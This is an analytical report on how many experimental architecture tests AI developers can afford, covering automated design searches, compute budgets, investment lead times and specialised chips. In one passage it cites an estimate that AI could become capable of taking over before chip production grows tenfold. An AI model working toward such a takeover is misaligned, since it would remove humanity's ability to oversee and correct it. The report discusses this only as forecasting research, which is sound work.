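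In a search published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested far fewer designs but trained each one for longer. Sixteen agents running on GPT-6 Astra, each primed with a different scientific background, had 80 attempts between them. Reviewer agents rejected some proposals before training, and others failed for other reasons, leaving 63 tested designs. The researchers retrained the best one at 1.3 billion parameters.

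A common rule of thumb puts the training cost of a language model at six FLOP per parameter per token. Applied to the sizes that the two groups report, it gives these rough totals:

| Search and stage | Designs | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP per design | FLOP for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH, first test | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| ASI-ARCH, second test | about 150 | 340 million | 1 billion | 2.0 × 10^18 | 3.1 × 10^20 |
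| ASI-ARCH, third test | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^20 |
| Liu and colleagues, search | 63 | 150 million | 15 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^20 |
| Liu and colleagues, confirmation | 1 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10^20 | 7.8 × 10^20 |

In both cases, confirming a handful of designs took about as much arithmetic as the search that found them, or more. ASI-ARCH took about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in total, less than 1/400,000 of the Grok 4 figure. Xu and colleagues report roughly 20,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour. So researchers can already test thousands of designs cheaply if very small tests are enough.

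Counting FLOP underestimates how much chip time the smallest tests take. The first stage of ASI-ARCH took about 10,000 GPU hours, or 5.6 hours per design. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP a second would finish the arithmetic for one of those models in two minutes. Tiny models leave most of a chip idle, and the hours presumably also cover measurement and failed runs. Dividing a supply of FLOP by the FLOP in a tiny test could therefore overestimate the number of possible tests a hundredfold.

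The ASI-ARCH results should also be discounted somewhat. The first filter let through 76% of the designs, so it can't have been very demanding, and a language model's opinion of each design made up a third of the score that guided the search. Xu and colleagues call 105 of the retested designs state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same counts of 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, says only that the 105 surpassed DeltaNet. At the largest size, the best of the five finalists scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers. The weakest finalist scored within a tenth of a point of DeltaNet.

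Selection may account for part of the gains. The five finalists improved by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the second number as evidence that the gains are real. It is some evidence, but the difference also suggests that more than half of the measured improvement came from choosing designs that suited the tests. The count of 1,773 designs is also generous, because ASI-ARCH made each new design by modifying one of its ten best earlier ones, all within a single family, and a stricter count would merge many of them.

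### Experiments and final training runs

The number of tests also depends on how much computing developers set aside for them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share on final training runs |
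|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI row is the least certain. It starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion, and estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, which would cost $170 million to $790 million at $2 per chip-hour. Leaving out one video model makes a similar difference to MiniMax's share, lowering it to about 12%.

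Only part of the rest of the money went on testing designs. Denain and Wu say it also paid for synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. They warn that research gets fewer FLOP per dollar than a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn a split of this kind into a number of tests, as part of a study of whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing:

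number of tests = x × (research computing ÷ computing for a frontier training run)

The ratio in brackets is the number of full-scale tests the developer has enough computing to run. The extrapolation factor, x, accounts for the use of smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000.

If everything outside the final training runs counts as research, OpenAI's 2024 figures give a ratio of research to final-run spending of about 9.4, enough for 9,400 tests that each cost 0.1% as much as the final runs. If only half of that money paid for tests, and the chips did half as much work per dollar, the number falls to about 2,350. Whitfill and Wu used a ratio of one to three, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training, which would allow only about 330 tests. The ratios probably differ because OpenAI's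 "training" budget included many runs besides the final ones. Epoch AI couldn't establish how the company separated research from training, so it combined the two budgets.

One leading developer could plausibly have run a few hundred to several thousand 0.1% tests in 2024. With 1% tests, every figure is ten times lower. AI 2027 projects that a leading company will eventually put 35% of its computing into research experiments and another 20% into generating training data, but this forecast comes from people who expect AI to take over the research.

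### Gains that appear only at scale

All of this assumes that a design that wins when small also wins when large. If two designs have the same exponent in their scaling laws, their curves keep the same relation at every size and the compute-equivalent gain is constant. A cheap test then measures it as well as an expensive one. If the exponents differ, the gain itself changes with size:

gain = k × C^(1 − b/b′)

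Here b is the old design's exponent, b′ is the new one's, C is the computing given to the old design, and k is a constant. Suppose b = 0.08, b′ = 0.10, and the two designs perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP the new design needs two and a half times as much computing as the old one, so a developer who tested there would reject it. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP it needs only 1/55 as much.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to several hundred published systems and estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It considered whether exponents had changed over the period and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues could not reproduce anything close to that gain in small models. Their own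 tests, combined with other studies' estimates for what they could not test, gave a gain of less than a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the size of 2023 models gives a 352-fold gain from the switch, for Transformers built the way developers first built them. The other large gain came from correcting an error in a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that developers with more computing should use relatively little of it on extra data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice was based partly on models that were too small, and at that size following it wasted almost no computing. By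 2023 the correction reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, the tests that use the least computing are the worst at identifying the designs that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could even do worse than its rivals when small and better when large, and nobody would discover this without running a large test. The ingredients they tested gave a 7.9-fold improvement together, rather than the 21.7-fold improvement expected from multiplying their separate effects, so a promising combination needs its own test.

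Their evidence consists largely of extrapolations from very small models. The share they assign to the two big changes holds up under a 25% error in the gap between the exponents, but the multipliers are more sensitive. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The pattern could also partly reflect selection, because developers who expected to train ever larger models had good reason to keep the designs that did well at large scale.

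*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight GPUs. That was enough to show the Transformer's advantage over older networks, though not its later value. About half of the 36 innovations took no more computing to develop than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. This is encouraging for small tests, but Barnett could only catalogue ideas that somebody had noticed, so any such list leaves out designs that looked bad when small but would have done well when large.

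Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. They rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so nobody has to train a model to see whether it learns. They would not count as new designs here, because the resulting model is the same.

The two automated searches are a more direct check, because the researchers trained some of the same designs at different sizes. About 30% of the designs that ASI-ARCH's operators picked for the second test failed it. The best design from Liu and colleagues won at the larger size in every category they measured, but its margins over its parent design changed a good deal. Its lead in finding facts hidden in a long text shrank from four points to less than half a point. On common-sense questions, it went from slightly behind the parent to almost two points ahead, and the parent fell from first to last among the four designs compared. Small gaps like these may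 be partly noise, but the ranking changed between two models that are both tiny by frontier standards. The larger one used less than a 600,000th of the computing estimated for Grok 4.

A small test can also mislead because of what it measures. Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only text prediction. Its winner did much better than the original search's winner on one of the two text-prediction tests, but worse on the other and on common-sense questions and retrieval. Loss is an average over very many tokens, and only a few of them decide whether an answer is right. A test that measures only loss takes little compute, but it may need a follow-up that takes more before its result can be trusted.

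### When tests grow with the frontier

Developers might respond to these problems by making their tests bigger as their models grow. The effect on the number of tests is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests this year and its research computing quadruples every year, a rate chosen for illustration:

| Computing per test | This year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
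|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 | 4,100 |
| Grows fourfold a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, 64 times as much hardware allows no extra tests, because the numerator and denominator of the ratio in Whitfill and Wu's formula have grown by the same factor.

The middle row is close to what Barnett measured. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computing, he found that the FLOP used to develop each one grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 3.38. In the table, that interval corresponds to about 1,700 to 9,900 tests after three years. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, or 0.2% of the Grok 4 figure. But Barnett added up all the experiments in each paper, so some of the growth may come from running more tests rather than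 larger ones. The computing strictly necessary for each innovation could also have been lower, because researchers tend to use what they have. Barnett expects that with less computing they would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner. The total computing used per innovation was higher than his figures, which leave out failed attempts that never reached a paper.

Better algorithms do not always let a developer run more tests for the same money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A developer who only needs to test at GPT-2's level can therefore run many more tests on the same budget. But the same progress makes frontier models better for their cost, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a developer who needs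 tests of a fixed fraction of frontier size gains nothing.

Better extrapolation would help. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on whether tests must grow with the frontier mixed. They argue that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and that more research could plausibly improve the technique. Other ways around the problem include experiments that use less computing and kinds of progress that need fewer experiments. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on extrapolation improving steadily. In the first row of the table, the tests stay the same size while frontier models, if they grow as fast as research computing, become 64 times as large. A test that started at 0.1% of frontier size would end at about 0.0016%. For its result to remain as useful, the extrapolation factor x would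 have to rise from 1,000 to 64,000 in three years.

Frontier training runs don't always grow as fast as the supply of computing. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, after increasing training computing roughly a hundredfold with each earlier generation. Epoch AI noted that this left more computing available relative to the size of training runs, enough for the runs to grow quickly again. Until a developer uses the extra computing to train a larger model, it can use it for tests. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. How many extra designs OpenAI tests with that money will depend largely on how big it makes its next models.

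## Estimating how fast investment adds computing

OpenAI can't use its $50 billion to run tests until it has spent the money on working chips, and how long that takes depends on whether the chips already exist. A developer can switch chips from serving customers to research almost immediately and can rent or buy existing ones within months, but new factories and power supplies take years. If the first roughly human-level AI led to much more investment, the number of tests would therefore rise in stages.

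### From investor to working chip

AI developers rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Those three and Meta spend the most on data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and he thinks they will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

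Until recently the four companies could easily pay for this out of income. In the first nine months of 2026 they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had taken in $144 billion more than they invested. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is seeking $95 billion. Investors are still providing money, but less willingly, and the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after they published their third-quarter results.

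The next stage is ordering capacity, which Anthropic does 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, also commits early to buying parts and factory capacity. Those commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects to fulfil $69 billion of them by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following year and the rest later.

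Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make the chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon. A new wafer factory has a long lead time, which is the time from the decision to build something to its use at scale. The researchers Greenblatt and Mallen point out that existing factories can switch from phone chips to AI chips much sooner. When they wrote, AI took up about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so AI output could have doubled between two and three times before it used all of that capacity. The capacity left to switch has probably shrunk a good deal since then, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the past year.

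Packaging joins the chip to its memory on a substrate, a small board that connects them to the rest of the server. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, would expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Kinsus expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the added capacity to arrive in the third quarter of 2028. The lead time is about 20 to 22 months, even though Kinsus is expanding on an existing campus.

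Data centres take about as long. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed the leases on nine buildings in Ohio with a combined 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, more than twice what their main tenant, OpenAI, had at the end of 2025. Each guarantee takes effect when its building is ready for use. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which is 18 to 29 months after the deal. The full lead time is presumably longer, since somebody must have chosen and planned the site before August.

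The wait for a power connection varies too much between places for one figure to be useful, so a forecaster does better to look up the connection date for a particular site. Anthropic warns investors about delays from permits, lawsuits and supply problems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users.

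Installation is quick by comparison. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out chips, needed about three months to install new hardware, but by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Cloud companies got the first racks of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chips, running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

Memory is probably the part in shortest supply now. Nvidia's commitments rose by $111 billion in the latest quarter, mainly because it bought memory several years ahead. Micron, a memory maker, announced in September that customers had contracted for more than 75% of its output for next year, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). Some buyers run out of data-centre buildings first. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

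### How spending responded to ChatGPT

The years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are the nearest thing to an experiment on how investment responds to a surprising AI system. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres, 110% more than a year earlier.

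Nvidia's sales jumped within about a year of ChatGPT's release, but installed computing took longer to build up. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore added 94% of the computing it had at the end of 2025 in the second and third years after ChatGPT's release. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a total across the large technology companies of about 2.5 million in early 2024 and 21.3 million in late 2025.

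Some of the money may have gone on higher prices. The two effects are related by

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

In 2025 the large cloud companies spent 1.7 times as much on capital projects as in 2024, and 2.7 times as much new computing was installed. Buyers therefore got about 1.6 times as much computing for each dollar, so higher prices can't explain much of that year's rise in spending. This comparison is rough, because other companies buy chips too and the cloud companies may have shifted money from buildings to servers.

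The 2023 jump in Nvidia's sales is harder to break down, because annual sales combine price and quantity. If Nvidia had charged 50% more for the same computing, for example, a fourfold rise in sales would have meant only 2.7 times as much computing. Until someone separates the two, forecasters shouldn't treat the fourfold rise in sales as a fourfold rise in computing.

For 2026 the evidence is mixed. Nvidia's revenue rose 103% in the year to October and its cost of sales rose about 92%, so wider profit margins explain little of the growth. But part of the extra cost comes from higher memory prices, which add no computing. Companies that rent chips have seen much bigger price increases. Customers who renewed contracts for Nvidia's older Hopper chips paid up to twice their original rate, and rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, according to Observer's *Even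 Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of 75% for its next fiscal year, when it also plans to revise its prices, so higher prices may account for part of that growth too.

Anthropic's recent growth shows the same delay in a single company. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but its spending on computing rose less than fourfold. It had ordered most of that capacity before it knew how strong demand would be. When demand exceeds what it has ordered, it buys short-term computing at a higher price.

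Growth after ChatGPT is also an optimistic guide to how fast computing could expand after the first roughly human-level AI. In 2023 AI used a small part of the world's chip production, so suppliers could expand partly by taking over existing capacity. Human-level AI would arrive after years of heavy spending, when a fourfold jump in sales would be much harder to supply.

### Moving, renting and buying existing chips

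A developer can get more research computing immediately by diverting it from customers. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its R&D computing by serving no users. Anthropic would gain less, because at least 66% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 already went to training, research and internal use. Moving the rest there would multiply that part by 1.5 at most, and would end the sales that brought in $16.3 billion in those six months, nearly twice what Anthropic spent on computing. Developers are more likely to divert some of their chips temporarily than all of them permanently.

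Renting takes longer but can add more. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Colossus 1's capacity was about a quarter of the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October and expects the full capacity by December, when it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. It could add this much computing in seven months because another company had already built the data centres and was willing to rent them out.

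Greenblatt and Mallen describe how a breakthrough could set off purchases like this on a much larger scale. A developer could raise money by demonstrating a very capable system, or earn money from using it, and buy chips that already exist or that existing factories can make. This would be a hardware overhang in the sense used here. Assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they estimate about a 60% chance that AI becomes capable of taking over before anyone has used AI to increase chip production more than tenfold. That estimate includes cases where rapid software progress leads to this outcome, so it isn't their probability for such purchases.

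Whether a buyer could find enough chips depends on whether chips already in use count as spare. Few seem to be idle, or rents would not have risen so much, but many are in other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems that choose advertisements and social-media posts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five large technology companies owned 71% of the total, so a buyer would need to persuade only a few owners. However, many of those owners have AI products of their own, and part of the computing they rent out is committed under long contracts.

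Doubling one developer's fleet looks feasible. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed another 1.74 million H100-equivalents to do so, about six times Colossus 1 and 11% of the computing in operation worldwide. A tenfold increase was impossible at any price, because it would have taken 17 million H100-equivalents and only 12 to 16 million were in operation.

Money matters less to the strongest developers than it did in 2023. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price Anthropic could pay for 2.6 million more, over twice its fleet at the end of 2025, but that many aren't for sale. An impressive demonstration would give such a company more money to spend on the same limited supply, so it would mostly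 bid up the price. It could help the cloud companies more, because their shareholders have begun to resist further spending, but the hardware they order would take a year or two to arrive.

Greenblatt and Mallen's argument therefore applies better to one developer than to the world. If OpenAI rents chips that another laboratory was using for experiments, the total number of tests stays about the same. The total rises only when the chips were previously used for other work, such as choosing advertisements.

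Leading developers will also have less computing left to buy as time passes. Epoch AI considers a case where the top two together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world's spending on AI hardware more than doubled every year, which Epoch AI thinks would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, its developer may already hold most of the computing it could buy.

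### Calculating research computing

A forecaster can turn a number of chips into research computing with one multiplication:

research computing per year = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in a year × share for research

A million H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation, the figure assumed earlier for tests. If half of that goes to research, the resulting 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP would be enough for about 13 tests of the size estimated for Grok 4, or 13,000 tests a thousandth as large.

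Epoch AI's published estimates for five developers can replace the round number of one million. The R&D shares for OpenAI and Anthropic come from reported figures, and those for the other three developers are assumptions.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | FLOP a year at 40% utilisation | Share for R&D | R&D FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2.2 × 10^28 | about half | 1.1 × 10^28 |
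| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2.0 × 10^28 | half (assumed) | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.5 × 10^28 | 66% or more | 9.9 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | half (assumed) | 6.3 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 7.8 × 10^27 | half (assumed) | 3.9 × 10^27 |

The five together come to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP a year, but each row is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million, which puts its R&D figure between 7.9 × 10^27 and 1.4 × 10^28. The last column is also an upper estimate of research computing in the strict sense, because it includes final training runs and, at Anthropic, the staff's own use of Claude. It also assumes 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for experiments given the idle time between them.

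The date matters as much as these other factors. The table assumes each fleet ran all year at its December size, but OpenAI's grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million during 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, and R&D got 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly half the figure in the table. If the fleet quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, it will average about 3.8 million, and R&D's half will be about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP. Using the December 2025 figure for both years would then give nearly twice the true figure for 2025 and less than half the true figure for 2026.

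### Measured growth and announced spending

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's own figure for 2025 is threefold growth. Price-performance, the computing a buyer gets for a dollar, has improved by only about 30% a year, which accounts for less than a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest depends on buyers spending more every year.

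If spending levelled off, the stock of computing would keep growing, but more slowly. Suppose the stock has just tripled, so that two thirds of it is new. If buyers then spend the same amount each year, and each year's chips provide 30% more computing for the same money, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, ignoring any chips they retire. A forecaster who expects investors to lose patience could use those rates instead of 3.3.

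These growth rates come from counts of chips. Spending announcements suggest much larger numbers, and treating them as installed computing would lead a forecaster to expect far too many tests. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. At New Carlisle's $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 18 million, almost as many as all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, when Google owned about five million. But Alphabet would need four and a half years to spend the $924 billion at its third-quarter pace of $51.4 billion, and some of the money will pay for energy rather than chips. Buildings also take a share, with about 35% of Alphabet's recent technical spending going on data-centre buildings.

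Estimates of a single company's total planned spending on computing can differ widely. Anthropic left its overall figure blank in the filing for its stock-market listing. Reuters, working from an earlier draft, reported at least $518 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range with that upper limit, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. The three sources counted different contracts, some of which Anthropic can cancel. Up to $150 billion of the capacity will arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

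Adding up announcements also counts the same chips several times. The parts for one Rubin rack can appear first in Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, then in Nvidia's revenue, then in Microsoft's capital expenditure, and finally in Anthropic's contract to rent the rack from Microsoft.

Sales figures are more accurate but still overstate how much computing is in use. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two, about 12 million were. The total grows so quickly that a delay of three to six months leaves 20% to 40% of all the AI computing ever sold not yet in use.

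## Judging what specialised chips gain and when they arrive

A fleet's computing power depends on the type of chips it contains as well as the number. A specialised chip gives up generality for speed or lower cost, so a developer that switches to one could run more tests with the same budget and electricity. Makers usually advertise the gain over chips already on sale, but a new chip takes two or three years to design, manufacture and install, and general chips improve in the meantime. A forecaster therefore needs to compare the specialised chip with the general chips that will be available when it arrives.

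### Where the energy goes

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, does a lot of work besides the arithmetic itself. For each operation, it reads an instruction, decodes it, fetches the numbers, combines them and stores the result. Hennessy's lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), give the energy each step takes on an older generation of chips, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

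| Step | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit numbers | 0.03 |
| Multiplying two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 |
| Using the registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use | 6 |
| Reading the nearest cache, a small memory on the chip | 10 |
| Control, for each instruction | 20–40 |
| Reading the largest cache | 100 |
| Reading memory outside the chip | 1,300–2,600 |

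When a CPU multiplies two 32-bit numbers that are already in its nearest cache, the control, registers, cache and multiplication together use between 40 and 60 picojoules. The multiplication itself uses only 3.7 picojoules, so a chip that did nothing except multiply would use about 11 to 16 times less energy.

Designers can get part of the gain from specialisation by cutting control logic, so that one instruction starts thousands of operations. Hennessy compares an Intel CPU core with the second version of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Control takes up 30% of the silicon in the CPU core and 2% in the TPU, while arithmetic units take up 21% in the CPU core and 39% in the TPU.

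Chips save more energy and area when they work with shorter numbers. Multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Floating-point numbers include an exponent, so they cover a much wider range. Training usually needs that range, so for its training chips Google adopted a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers but is less exact.

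The largest saving comes from moving data less. The first TPU had a 256 by 256 grid of multipliers, known as a systolic array. Each multiplier holds one of the network's parameters, and the inputs pass from neighbour to neighbour across the grid, so the chip reads a number once and uses it many times. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, puts the reuse at more than a hundredfold and the cut in energy overhead at more than tenfold. Reuse matters even more for data from outside the chip. Reading 64 bits from there uses 1,300 picojoules, or 650 for each 32-bit number. If the chip uses each number a hundred times, the energy falls to 6.5 picojoules per use.

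Better manufacturing has reduced the energy needed for arithmetic much more than the energy needed to read memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts a 32-bit operation at 1.31 picojoules on a newer, 7-nanometre chip, but a read from memory outside the chip still takes about 1,300. The read now takes nearly 1,000 times as much energy as the operation, up from about 350 times. Improving only the arithmetic therefore addresses a shrinking share of total energy use.

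These savings can also be made only a limited number of times. If 39% of a chip already does arithmetic, filling the whole chip with arithmetic units would give it at most 2.6 times as many. Modern GPUs have also adopted many of the same ideas, including dedicated matrix units and short number formats. Hennessy sums up the first decade of specialised chips as "Easy gains largely harvested". A hundredfold advantage over a CPU therefore gives little idea of the advantage over an H100.

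### Google's first TPU

Google had discussed special hardware since 2006 but saw little point while its data centres had capacity to spare. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It started the TPU project late that year, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had chips in its data centres 15 months later.

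The 2017 paper compares the TPU with an Nvidia K80 GPU and an Intel CPU that Google was using at the same time. Google was measuring its own chip, but it reported the results with unusual candour. The size of the TPU's advantage depends a good deal on the comparison.

| Comparison | TPU's advantage |
|---|---|
| Speed against the GPU, weighted by Google's use | 15 times |
| Speed against the GPU, by application | 1 to 60 times |
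| Work per watt against the GPU, leaving out the host computer | 25 to 29 times |
| Work per watt against the GPU, including the host | 14 to 16 times |
| Work per watt against the CPU, leaving out the host | 41 to 83 times |
| The same, if the CPU also used 8-bit numbers throughout | 12 to 24 times |

Jouppi and colleagues based the last row on a single application, so it is a rough estimate. It suggests that more than two thirds of the specialised chip's advantage over the CPU came from using shorter numbers, which the CPU could also do.

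Nvidia also narrowed the gap quickly. At peak speed the TPU did about 33 times as many operations a second as one K80 chip in Google's set-up. By the time the paper appeared, Nvidia's P40 had cut that lead to about twofold. The P40 used over three times as much power, so the TPU was still well ahead per watt, even though the P40 was made with a newer manufacturing process. But a forecaster who assumed a lasting 33-fold lead in speed would have been badly wrong within about two years.

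The short schedule made the chip slower and less energy-efficient than it could have been. Google's engineers gave it slow memory, and later calculated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the chip's speed. They also left out many power-saving features, and at a tenth of full load the chip drew 88% of its full power.

The first TPU had a more basic limitation for testing designs, because it could only run finished models. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) explains that training needs more memory, since the chip must keep intermediate results until it adjusts the parameters. Training also needs numbers with more bits, more flexible programming and many chips working on one problem. Google decided to build a training chip in late 2014 and had deployed it by May 2017, about two and a half years later. TPU v3 followed in 2018 with 2.7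 times the peak speed. The team changed little of the logic because it was still getting v2 running. A modest revision can therefore arrive in about a year.

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that Google's largest TPU supercomputers became 3,600 times as fast between 2017 and 2025. They present this as an answer to the "accelerator wall", the argument that after the first couple of generations a specialised chip improves mostly because manufacturing does. But the newest machine has 36 times as many chips as the oldest, and it uses 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which doubles the count of operations. The gain per chip at equal precision is therefore 50-fold. The newer chips also draw more power, so the gain per watt at equal precision is nearer 15-fold, or about 1.4 times a year. This is a good record, but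 better manufacturing contributed to it, so it does little to refute the argument.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners moved from general chips to dedicated ones. They compete by running one calculation, SHA-256, on slightly different inputs until somebody gets a result small enough to earn new coins. After GPUs and before dedicated chips, miners used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange by loading a new configuration. Lopp's *The Future of Bitcoin Mining* gives the dates for the main stages.

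| Hardware | Period | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009–2010 | starting point |
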